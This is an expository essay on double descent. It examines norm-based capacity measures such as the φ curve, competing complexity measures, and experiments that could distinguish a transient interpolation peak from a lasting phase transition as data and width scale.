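A network's parameter count is the same whether training leaves its weights small or large, so it misses the effects of anything that happens during training, such as the weight decay that largely removed the peak from Nakkiran and colleagues' CNNs. Peter Bartlett argued in 1998 that the size of a network's weights matters more for classification than the size of the network, and many later bounds on test error depend on a norm. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues continue this work by calculating how the excess risk depends on the squared parameter norm.

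Measuring complexity by norm is especially attractive past the interpolation threshold. If a narrow model interpolates the data, a wider one that contains it can represent the same solution with the extra weights set to zero. The smallest norm among interpolating solutions therefore can't rise as the model grows. It usually falls, which makes the wider model simpler by this measure.

### A line and a hyperbola

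For linear regression with equally varying inputs, the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution approaches

r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Below the threshold, the solution equals the true weights on average, which contributes r² to its squared norm, and noise adds some variance. Above the threshold, the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of the data contributes r²/γ, and the remaining r²(1 − 1/γ) is the bias in the excess risk.

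The noise term is the same in the squared norm as in the risk because every input has variance one. For example, an error of 2 in one weight adds 4 to the squared norm on average and 4 to the expected squared error. The table uses r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| γ | Signal part of norm | Noise part of norm | Squared norm | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
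| 1.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| 1.46 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 9.1 |

Wang and colleagues eliminate γ from the formulas. Below the threshold, the excess risk is simply the squared norm minus r², which is a straight line. Above it, the two quantities satisfy

(excess risk + σ²)² = (squared norm − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²

This is a hyperbola whose lowest point is at a squared norm of r² − σ², or 9 in the example. As γ increases from zero, the model moves up the straight line until both quantities become infinite at the threshold. It then moves down the hyperbola to a squared norm of 9. After that, the norm keeps falling, but the risk rises to the null risk of 10.

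Below the threshold, the line stays straight when the inputs have unequal variances, but its slope changes. If half the inputs have variance 1 and the other half 0.01, each extra unit of squared norm adds only about 0.02 to the risk, because nearly all of the extra norm is in the weights on the low-variance inputs, which hardly affect the predictions.

### The φ curve for random features

In the linear example, the risk rises at large γ because the task grows with the model. A random features model keeps the task fixed. Wang and colleagues divide each feature by √p, so that spreading the same function over more units doesn't shrink the norm by itself. Write N∞ and R∞ for the squared norm and the excess risk at infinite width. Past the threshold, their formulas can be rearranged into

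squared norm = N∞ + N∞/(γ − 1)

excess risk = R∞ + kN∞/(γ − 1)

where k depends on the features and the number of examples but not on the width. Both quantities contain the same fading term, so a plot of one against the other is a straight line with slope k.

The earlier ReLU example, with three examples per input dimension, r² = 10 and σ² = 1, gives these values:

| γ | Squared norm, relative to infinite width | Excess risk |
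|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.60 |

Each time the relative norm falls by 1, the risk falls by about 2.45. (Without the division by √p, the line would still be straight, but the norm would fall to zero instead of N∞.)

Below the threshold, the curve is U-shaped. In one example, the variances of the underlying features fall as i^(−1.5). While the model is very narrow, doubling the number of features raises the squared norm by about a quarter and cuts the risk by more than half. Closer to the threshold, variance dominates the error, and the risk rises with the norm.

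The whole curve therefore runs to the right along a U, goes to infinity at the threshold, and returns along a nearly straight line below the U. The published version, *The φ Curve* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is named after this shape and concludes that there is a phase transition between the under- and over-parameterised regimes but no double descent.

Wang and colleagues also say that, of two models with the same norm, the over-parameterised one consistently has the lower risk. This is true in their random features experiments, but their linear formulas imply the opposite. In the linear example, at a squared norm of 19, the excess risk is 9 for the under-parameterised model and 10.8 for the over-parameterised one.

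The formulas describe large systems. For random features models, the paper bounds the error at finite sizes for the noise part of the norm, but leaves bounds for the signal part to future work. Simulations with 100 examples agree well with the predicted curves.

### Width is missing from the plot

The conclusion is reasonable for random features as a statement about how risk depends on norm, but it doesn't rule out a peak over width. Wang and colleagues plot risk against γ for the same model and find the usual peak at γ = 1. The straight line on the plot of risk against norm is the second descent, with wider models further to the left.

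The line also doesn't show how quickly the peak fades. Suppose the fading term were 1/√(γ − 1) instead of 1/(γ − 1). At γ = 101, it would be 0.1 rather than 0.01, so a model would need to be far wider to reach the same error. But the term would still appear in both the norm and the risk, so the plot would show the same line. The isotropic linear model has this problem too, because its norm and risk share the noise term σ²/(γ − 1). To find out whether that term fades, one has to know the model's width at each point.

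Norm is also an outcome of training, not something the experimenter sets. In minimum-norm regression, the experimenter chooses the inputs and the amount of data, and the norm follows from these choices. Very different choices can lead to almost the same norm, as γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1 do in the first table. So we can't use the relationship between norm and risk in a width sweep to predict how risk would change if someone changed the norm by other means.

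A ridge penalty is one such means, and it can reverse the relationship. Wang and colleagues show that, with the best penalty for each dataset size, the excess risk in the isotropic model equals r² minus the squared norm. In the earlier ridge example, the squared norm therefore rises from 4.3 with 500 examples to about 9.2 with 2,000, while the excess risk falls from 5.7 to 0.84. The solution grows because the best penalty shrinks it less towards zero when there is more data.

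The same norm also corresponds to different risks when the dataset size changes. When the variances fall as i^(−1.5), ten times as much data makes the slope k about 32 times smaller, so an increase in norm that would seriously harm a model trained on 1,000 examples may barely matter for one trained on 10,000.

The "phase transition" in this work is the switch at p = n from one relationship between risk and norm to another. This agrees with the other exact results for linear models, in which the threshold stays sharp as data and model grow together. But the usual formulas for risk against γ show the switch just as clearly, so plotting risk against norm adds no new evidence for it.

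Wang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that norm is the best measure of a model's capacity. They are less cautious in the abstract of *The φ Curve*, where they say that "appropriate" measures recover the classical U-shape. This raises the question of how to decide which measures are appropriate, particularly for neural networks, which have many norms to choose from.

### Which norm, in a trained network?

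Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels corrupted. They trained each width ten times, for 2,000 epochs per run. The test loss showed the usual double descent as the hidden layer grew, and the peak was taller with more label noise. They then plotted the loss against each of four other measures instead of the number of parameters.

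| Measure | What it adds up | Change with width | Double descent on this axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Squares of all the weights | Rises throughout | Yes |
| Frobenius distance | Squares of the changes from the starting weights | Rises, falls slightly, then seems to rise again | Unclear |
| Spectral complexity | A product and sum of several matrix norms | Rises throughout | Yes |
| Path norm | Squared weights multiplied along each path from input to output | Rises, then falls | No |

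Plotting risk against the path norm gives a curve much like the one for random features, U-shaped below the threshold and nearly straight above it. Wang and colleagues call the path norm the most suitable of the four and note that an earlier comparison of complexity measures also favoured it. Without some independent support like this, the choice would be circular, because one could keep trying norms until double descent disappeared.

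The Frobenius norm results are a reason not to assume that conclusions from linear models carry over to these networks. This norm is the direct counterpart of the one in the linear formulas, yet past the threshold it rises while the test loss falls. *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks* reports a similar problem with other norms, citing a 2019 finding by Behnam Neyshabur and co-workers that group and matrix norms grew with network size and didn't correlate with test error.

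The random starting weights are a likely reason. Under the initialisation scheme that Wang and colleagues used, a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs starts with a squared Frobenius norm of about 110 if it has 50 hidden units and about 900 if it has 1,000. Training may hardly change many of these weights, in which case the norm mostly reflects the number of random starting weights rather than what the network learned.

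The path norm partly shares this problem. By the same calculation, ignoring bias parameters, its starting value rises to about 32 at 89 hidden units and falls to about 17 at 1,000. Some of its rise and fall with width may therefore be present before training. The experiments don't separate this effect from learning, although label noise presumably adds much more to the path norm near the threshold.

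### A norm can peak when the risk doesn't

Even in linear models, a peak in the norm doesn't guarantee a peak in the risk. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2023) study a model whose p inputs contain a signal along one direction plus random noise. The labels depend only on the signal. The noise in each input has variance 1/p, so the total size of the noise stays at about 1 regardless of p.

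They fit the model with a ridge penalty μ² and vary p for a fixed number of examples. For suitable penalties, they prove that the norm has a local maximum at p = n/(1 + μ²). With 1,000 examples and μ = 1, this is at 500 inputs. Their formula gives these approximate values when the signal and its true weight have size one:

| Inputs | Squared norm | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 1.20 | 0.0024 |
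| 900 | 1.17 | 0.0013 |

The norm has a shallow peak, but the risk falls throughout because noise in a new example increases the error by the squared norm divided by p, the number of inputs. Between 100 and 500 inputs, the squared norm rises by only about an eighth while p grows fivefold, so the error from noise falls sharply.

The result depends on which quantity is varied. When Li and Sonthalia fix p and vary the number of examples instead, the risk peaks at the same ratio. Because p stays constant, a larger norm does more harm. In the width sweep, the risk peaks for a weak penalty of μ = 0.1 but not for μ = 0.2 or 0.5.

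None of these are interpolation peaks, since the penalised model doesn't fit its labels exactly, but they do show that a peak in norm doesn't always mean a peak in risk. The norm can still be useful in other settings. In a second example by Li and Sonthalia, 400 of 1,000 training examples lie along a single direction. The risk peaks at about 600 inputs rather than 1,000, because those 400 examples constrain only one combination of weights. The norm blows up at the same place, so here it locates the peak better than comparing p with n does.

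### Lower error from a larger norm

Another test is to change the norm directly by multiplying every weight by a constant c, which multiplies the squared norm by c². If a smaller norm were always better, the best c would never be above 1.

Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, proves that the minimum-norm solution is too small in some very over-parameterised linear models, so multiplying it by a factor c above 1 lowers the test error. The inputs must have unequal variances, and the signal must lie mainly in the high-variance directions.

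The earlier example of benign overfitting helps explain this. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak inputs whose total variance is 100, the strong input gets only about half its true weight.

If the true weight and the noise variance are both 1, the excess risk is about 0.27, nearly all of it due to the missing half of the strong input's weight. Doubling all the weights restores that half but quadruples the variance from the fitted noise. The variance is still small because the weak inputs spread the noise thinly, so the excess risk falls to about 0.06 while the squared norm quadruples.

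With equally varying inputs and noisy labels, the opposite adjustment helps. At γ = 1.1 in the first table, the best constant is about 0.48, which reduces the excess risk from 10.9 to 5.7. Without noise, Freeman finds that the best constant for such inputs is exactly 1. So the norm alone can't show whether it is too large or too small, because that depends on where the signal and the noise are.

Freeman's condition for inflation to help requires the signal to be more concentrated in high-variance directions than a randomly oriented signal would be, by a margin that grows with the label noise. Under stronger conditions, inflation reduces the error by at least a fixed fraction, even if the signal becomes vanishingly weak relative to the noise. Freeman also observed the improvement on several real datasets.

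These results concern models with far more inputs than examples, where the minimum-norm solution is already heavily shrunk. They are consistent with the explanation of the interpolation peak, where the weights are too large because the model has fitted noise along poorly measured directions. But past the peak, a falling norm doesn't prove that a model is improving.

### The dispute over complexity measures

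In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued that double descent is an artefact of plotting risk against the parameter count. They proposed replacing the count with a measure other than norm, which applies to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The measure is the sum of the squared weights on the labels, averaged over new inputs and multiplied by n.

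A model that always predicts the average label gives each of the n labels a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a single label a weight of 1, so it has n effective parameters. In general, the effective number of parameters is n/σ² times the variance due to label noise, as Wang and colleagues point out for ridge regression. This number therefore peaks at the threshold and then falls as the model widens.

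Allerbo and Schön object that such a measure implicitly contains the generalisation error, so double descent disappears by construction. This objection is strong where the error is mostly variance, since the plot then shows a quantity against a multiple of itself. It is overstated in general, because the measure contains no bias. Wang and colleagues object, conversely, that the measure contains no information about the target, so it can't predict the risk when bias dominates.

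Allerbo and Schön propose an alternative measure of complexity based on a model's features, the quantities it combines into a prediction. They take the feature vectors for two random inputs, square the cosine of the angle between them, average over pairs and subtract the result from 1. If every input has the same features, the model can only output a constant, and its complexity is 0. If the features of different inputs are always at right angles, the model can change its prediction for one input without affecting the others, and its complexity is 1.

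A third measure, degrees of freedom, is the sum of the learnabilities from the formula for kernel regression. The table compares all three measures in isotropic linear regression with 1,000 examples, again with r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Parameters | Effective parameters | Degrees of freedom | Feature-based complexity | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.9980 | 1 |
| 900 | 9,000 | 900 | 0.9989 | 9 |
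| 1,100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9991 | 10.9 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 1,000 | 0.9999 | 9.1 |

The widest model is the most complex by number of features but the simplest by effective parameters. It has the same degrees of freedom as every other model past the threshold, so plotting risk against degrees of freedom would put the whole second descent on a single vertical line. The choice of measure does not change the risk in the last column.

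The disagreement partly reflects a real distinction between what a model could represent and what it has learned. Random forests are an example. In the 2019 experiments by Belkin and colleagues, forests became more complex first by growing a single tree to as many as 2,000 leaves, then by increasing the number of trees from 1 to 20. Averaging more trees reduces the variance, so the number of effective parameters falls. But Allerbo and Schön prove that averaging also makes the features of different inputs less alike, which raises their measure of complexity. When risk is plotted against this measure, forests still show a second descent, and so do random Fourier features, a random features model built from waves.

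When Allerbo and Schön plotted risk against their complexity measure, double descent disappeared for both neural networks and gradient boosting (a method that adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). The features of these models change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over the whole run and give more weight to steps that reduce the training loss more. For networks, their measure is therefore also an outcome of training. The result suggests that wide networks fit the data using simpler features than narrower ones do, but it is not evidence against a peak when risk is plotted against width.

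Wilson uses effective dimensionality to explain the second descent. It is the sum of h/(h + a) over the eigenvalues h of the training loss's Hessian, where a is a positive constant. A direction in which the loss curves sharply compared with a counts as nearly one dimension, and a flat direction counts as almost none. For example, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give about 1.5 effective dimensions when a = 1.

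Wilson finds that this number closely follows the second descent in an 18-layer ResNet and in a linear random features model when the training loss is low. On this account, wider networks have lower test error because the data fix fewer directions in their parameter space, and training tends to find solutions that are easier to compress. Unlike the φ curve, this comparison plots error and complexity separately against width, so a reader can see whether both fall as the network grows.

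## Which measurements would tell a fading peak from a lasting transition?

Varying only the width can't distinguish between the readings of "transient", because under all of them the peak fades as a network gets wider on the same data. Researchers would also have to vary the amount of data and look closely at the interpolation threshold for each dataset size. Linear regression is a good trial run for this experiment because an exact formula gives the right answer in advance.

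### A peak that grows with the data

In Belkin and colleagues' exact formula for Gaussian inputs, the noise part of the risk is σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2. The table uses σ² = 1.

| Parameters | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| n + 10 | 11.1 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 1.05n | 25 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 2n | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10n | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

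With 100 examples, the error falls from 100 at p = 102 to 0.11 at p = 1,000, so the peak fades with width. But at p = n + 2 the error equals n, so the peak grows with the dataset, whereas a small-sample artefact would shrink. The peak also gets narrower relative to n, just as phase transitions sharpen with size. Going from n + 2 to n + 3 parameters always halves the error, and that one parameter is 1% of the threshold size when n = 100 but 0.01% when n = 10,000.

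An experiment can easily miss the peak's growth. If a laboratory tested model sizes only 5% apart, its highest measurement past the threshold might be at 1.05n, where the error falls from 25 to 20 as the dataset grows, so the peak would seem to be flattening. The gaps between model sizes therefore have to shrink relative to n as n increases. In a network, each hidden unit adds many parameters (795 in the digit classifier), so it is more precise to approach the threshold by adding a few training examples at a time.

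The median error across runs is a safer measure of the peak's height than the mean. The expected error is infinite from p = n − 1 to p = n + 1. At p = n + 2 and p = n + 3 it is finite, but the error's variance between datasets is still infinite, so one run with a very large error can dominate a mean over 20 runs.

### Penalties and time limits that hide the growth

A ridge penalty keeps the peak bounded if the penalty grows in proportion to n. Suppose that λ = cn, where λ multiplies the sum of squared weights and the loss is the sum of squared errors. In a large system, the noise part of the risk at p = n is then

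σ²(u − 1)²/(4u), with u = √(1 + 4/c)

For small c this is about σ²/(2√c), which doesn't depend on n. The next table again uses σ² = 1.

| Penalty λ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (at p = n + 2) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.01n | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last row matters most in practice, because training losses are usually averages over the examples rather than sums. Constant weight decay with an average loss is equivalent to a summed loss with a ridge penalty that grows with n. The peak height would then stay at 4.5 under joint scaling, whereas without the penalty it would grow without limit. Urfin and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, which may be why the peak height in their random features model doesn't depend on n.

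Li and Goldenfeld (2026) derived the same square-root law for linear regression in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem* and confirmed it in simulations with 10,000 examples. They compare the penalty to a finite system size in physics, which also rounds off a divergence and slightly shifts where it appears to be.

Limited training time also limits the peak's height. Li and Goldenfeld calculated that, without a penalty, the error at the threshold keeps growing as about 0.66σ²√t, where t is the number of steps times the step size, with the inputs divided by √p. At t = 10,000 the peak can't be much higher than 66σ², however large the dataset is. The peak takes a time of order n² to reach a height of order n, so with ten times as much data, it needs about a hundred times as much training to reach that height.

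Few laboratories could afford that for a large network, but they could look for a data collapse instead. Li and Goldenfeld multiplied the error by |1 − γ| and plotted it against (1 − γ)²t. Near the threshold, the curves for different values of γ fell on a single curve. This collapse is evidence of a transition even if no run is long enough to show the full peak. So far the collapse is established only for linear regression, and Li and Goldenfeld expect that other kinds of network may follow different power laws.

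### Finding the threshold at each dataset size

In a trained network, the laboratory has to find the threshold by measuring the training error and stating the tolerance within which it counts as zero. The tolerance should be well below σ²/n, which is roughly what one unfitted direction adds to the average squared training error. Otherwise networks will count as interpolating before they have fitted the directions that cause the peak.

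The threshold is not always at p = n. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports a peak in a physical network with 32 parameters and five training examples, or 6.4 parameters per example. The paper suggests that the network effectively has fewer parameters than its nominal count. Singh and colleagues could also shift the threshold of a linear model at will by adding redundancy to the data matrix. The threshold depends on the loss as well. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020), the peak for logistic loss, a two-class form of cross-entropy, occurs where a linear boundary on the features can first separate the classes.

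Scaling parameters and data together at a fixed p/n can move a model away from its threshold. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) describes a model with a sharp peak where the number of parameters is proportional to n^(1/(α₁ + 1)), where α₁ is an exponent of the model. If α₁ = 1, a hundred times as much data raises the threshold only tenfold. If a laboratory started at the threshold and also made the model a hundred times larger, the model would be ten times the threshold size, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that the peak had flattened. Experiments should therefore measure the threshold as the data grows and increase the width to match it.

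Training time also moves the threshold. In Urfin and colleagues' U-Nets, the peak appeared only after enough training and then moved to narrower networks as training continued. Comparisons between dataset sizes are fair only if each run is equally close to convergence.

### Height, breadth and the return of the peak

More data usually lowers the whole test error curve, including its peak. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports that in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the error in the worsening part of the curve falls once there is enough data. That fall doesn't show that the peak is disappearing. The peak's height is better measured as the error at the threshold minus the error of a much wider network trained on the same data.

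Testing whether the peak diverges also requires an error measure with no upper limit, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Classification error can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing in proportion to n even if the underlying outputs do. Spigler and colleagues found sharp peaks with up to 50,000 MNIST images, so the peak is unlikely to be an artefact of using only a few thousand examples, but a bounded error can't show whether it diverges.

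If the peak gets higher and narrower along the interpolation threshold, it isn't a small-sample artefact. If it gets lower, that supports the artefact explanation only once the laboratory has ruled out coarse steps, penalties and short training as causes.

The laboratory should test whether wide networks are immune to the peak by adding more and more data to its widest network. If the peak comes back, that rules out immunity for that architecture and task. A network with 10,000 parameters is large enough for this test, because with 100 examples it can already be a hundred times past its threshold. Repeating the test with networks ten and a hundred times larger would show whether the peak returns at those sizes too.

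A data sweep can produce other features that look like the interpolation peak:

- **A second peak:** *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) shows that finite networks trained by gradient descent can have triple descent. Changing the width tells the peaks apart, because the linear peak of d'Ascoli and colleagues stays at n = d.
- **An early disadvantage of finite width:** Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, found that a finite network can start to do worse than an infinitely wide one when n is only about the square root of the width. A hundred times as much width delays this by only a factor of ten. This disadvantage can begin long before the network has trouble fitting its data.
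- **No peak at all:** with clean labels, the network may never return to its threshold, so a fixed share of the labels should be random.

### Signs of a transition that don't depend on test error

If the jamming account is right, the function norm should grow sharply near the threshold. It would count against that account if the norm stayed modest however long training continued, but a norm may level off in a single run only because training time was limited. The parameter norm is a weaker test because the random starting weights can dominate it. With each measurement of either norm, the laboratory should record the width, which the φ curve does not show.

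The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix is a more specific measurement. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of two training outputs with respect to the weights. With K outputs per example, the matrix has Kn rows and columns however wide the network is, so its eigenvalues can feasibly be computed for wide networks with modest datasets, unlike those of Singh and colleagues' p × p Hessian. In the linear model, the smallest eigenvalue at the threshold is about 1/n² of the average. For two-layer networks with N hidden units and d inputs in the lazy regime, *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) proves a lower bound on this eigenvalue once Nd exceeds n by a logarithmic factor.

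If the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel stayed well away from zero along the threshold as n grew, the mechanism known from linear regression couldn't be producing the peak. A different mechanism still could, as with the hinge loss. Duplicate training images can make this measurement misleading, because they make the smallest eigenvalue zero at every width. With cross-entropy, the Hessian is a poor substitute for the tangent kernel because it can be close to zero when the network is confident, even if the network's gradients are not small. For each two-class prediction with confidence q, the Hessian contains a factor q(1 − q), which is only about 0.001 when q is 99.9%.

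Li and Goldenfeld's analysis suggests another test, which needs no label noise. In linear regression below the threshold, training eventually erases any small change to the starting weights. Above it, a fraction (γ − 1)/γ of the change remains, in directions that the data don't constrain. This fraction is 9% at γ = 1.1, 50% at γ = 2 and 90% at γ = 10. A laboratory could train pairs of networks from slightly different starting weights and measure how much of the difference remains after training.

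The test would be harder to interpret in deep networks. Some changes to the weights of a ReLU network never affect its outputs, so differences of this kind could persist below the threshold as well. Small networks can also get stuck in different solutions. Weight decay, by contrast, would erase differences even far above the threshold.

### Averaging, label noise and tuning

Comparing single networks with averaged ones shows how much of the peak is variance, but not whether the transition lasts. The laboratory should average over training sets as well as starting weights. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found that the choice of training data causes most of the variance in wide networks, so averaging networks trained on the same data leaves that variance in place. Urfin and colleagues avoided this problem by training ten U-Nets on separate sets of images.

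The number of networks averaged matters near the threshold. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that averaging three networks removed most of the variance due to starting weights in ResNets trained on ImageNet photographs. Those networks trained for only two epochs with heavy data augmentation, so they were probably far from interpolating. In the random features model, reducing an extra error of 100 to 1 takes a hundred networks. In Cheng and Spiegel's random-label experiment, 16 weren't enough.

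*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that, past the threshold, the variance over starting weights falls in inverse proportion to width, whether or not the network learns features. The laboratory can check for this rate. Geiger and colleagues also found that averages of networks just past the threshold did slightly better than averages of much wider ones, so a slow rise in the averaged error with width is not a sign that the peak is returning.

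Researchers should also run each experiment with both clean and noisy labels. If the peak disappears with clean labels, it required label noise, but the threshold may not have. Adding noise also moves the threshold, so researchers have to locate it again before comparing peak heights.

Finally, the laboratory should run every experiment without regularisation, then again with the penalty and stopping time tuned at each size on separate validation data. The unregularised runs test for a transition, and the tuned runs show whether it affects networks people would use in practice.

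### What each reading predicts

The "lasting transition" column assumes noisy labels, no penalty, and a loss for which the linear mechanism applies.

| Experiment | Lasting transition | Wide networks are immune | Small-sample artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the network, same data | Extra error fades | Extra error fades | Extra error fades |
| Add data to the widest network | Peak returns | Peak never returns | Peak is lower when it returns at larger n |
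| Grow data and width along the threshold | Peak gets higher and narrower | No clear prediction | Peak flattens |
| Measure the smallest kernel eigenvalue at the threshold, relative to the average | Approaches zero as n grows | Very wide networks never reach this point | Dip becomes less pronounced as n grows |
| Average many networks | Peak shrinks | Peak shrinks | Peak shrinks |
| Tune the penalty | Peak shrinks or disappears | Peak shrinks or disappears | Peak shrinks or disappears |

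The second and third experiments are the most informative. A peak of constant height along the threshold would be evidence against an artefact, but it would not show that the transition sharpens. The eigenvalue measurements and the data collapse would then matter more.

### What existing studies have measured

Published studies cover most of these measurements, but usually one or two at a time.

| Study | What it varied | Main measurements | What it leaves open |
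|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues, *Deep Double Descent* | Width, data, training time, label noise | Training and test error | How peak height scales along the threshold |
| Geiger and colleagues, width sweeps | Width, training time | Function norm, single and averaged networks | How the peak changes with dataset size |
| Geiger and colleagues, phase diagram | Width, data, scale of starting weights | Whether training fits the data, averaged error | Peak height along the threshold |
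| Singh and colleagues | Width, loss function | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | Much larger networks |
| Cheng and Spiegel | Width, label noise | Single and averaged networks | How the peak changes with dataset size |
| Wang and colleagues, trained networks | Width, label noise | Four norm-based measures | How the peak changes with dataset size |
| Urfin and colleagues, U-Nets | Width, data, noise draws, training time | Test loss, bias and variance | Joint scaling with training time matched to the data |
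| Li and Goldenfeld | γ, training time, penalty | Power laws and data collapse | Networks with hidden layers |

Among the trained networks in the table, Urfin and colleagues' U-Nets come closest to a joint scaling experiment. The peak moved to larger networks as the number of images grew. Its height also depended on the number of images, which it did not in their random features model. Urfin and colleagues suggest that feature learning may be responsible but leave the question for future work.

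That dependence is hard to interpret because every U-Net trained for the same number of steps. For the same number of noise draws per image, the U-Nets made only a sixteenth as many passes over the largest dataset (8,192 images) as over the smallest (512). In linear regression, such a limit on training time would lower the peak more for larger datasets. Repeating the sweep with longer training for larger datasets would separate the effect of dataset size from that of incomplete training. Running the same test on an ordinary regression task would also avoid the repeated noise draws, which make the diffusion threshold unusual.
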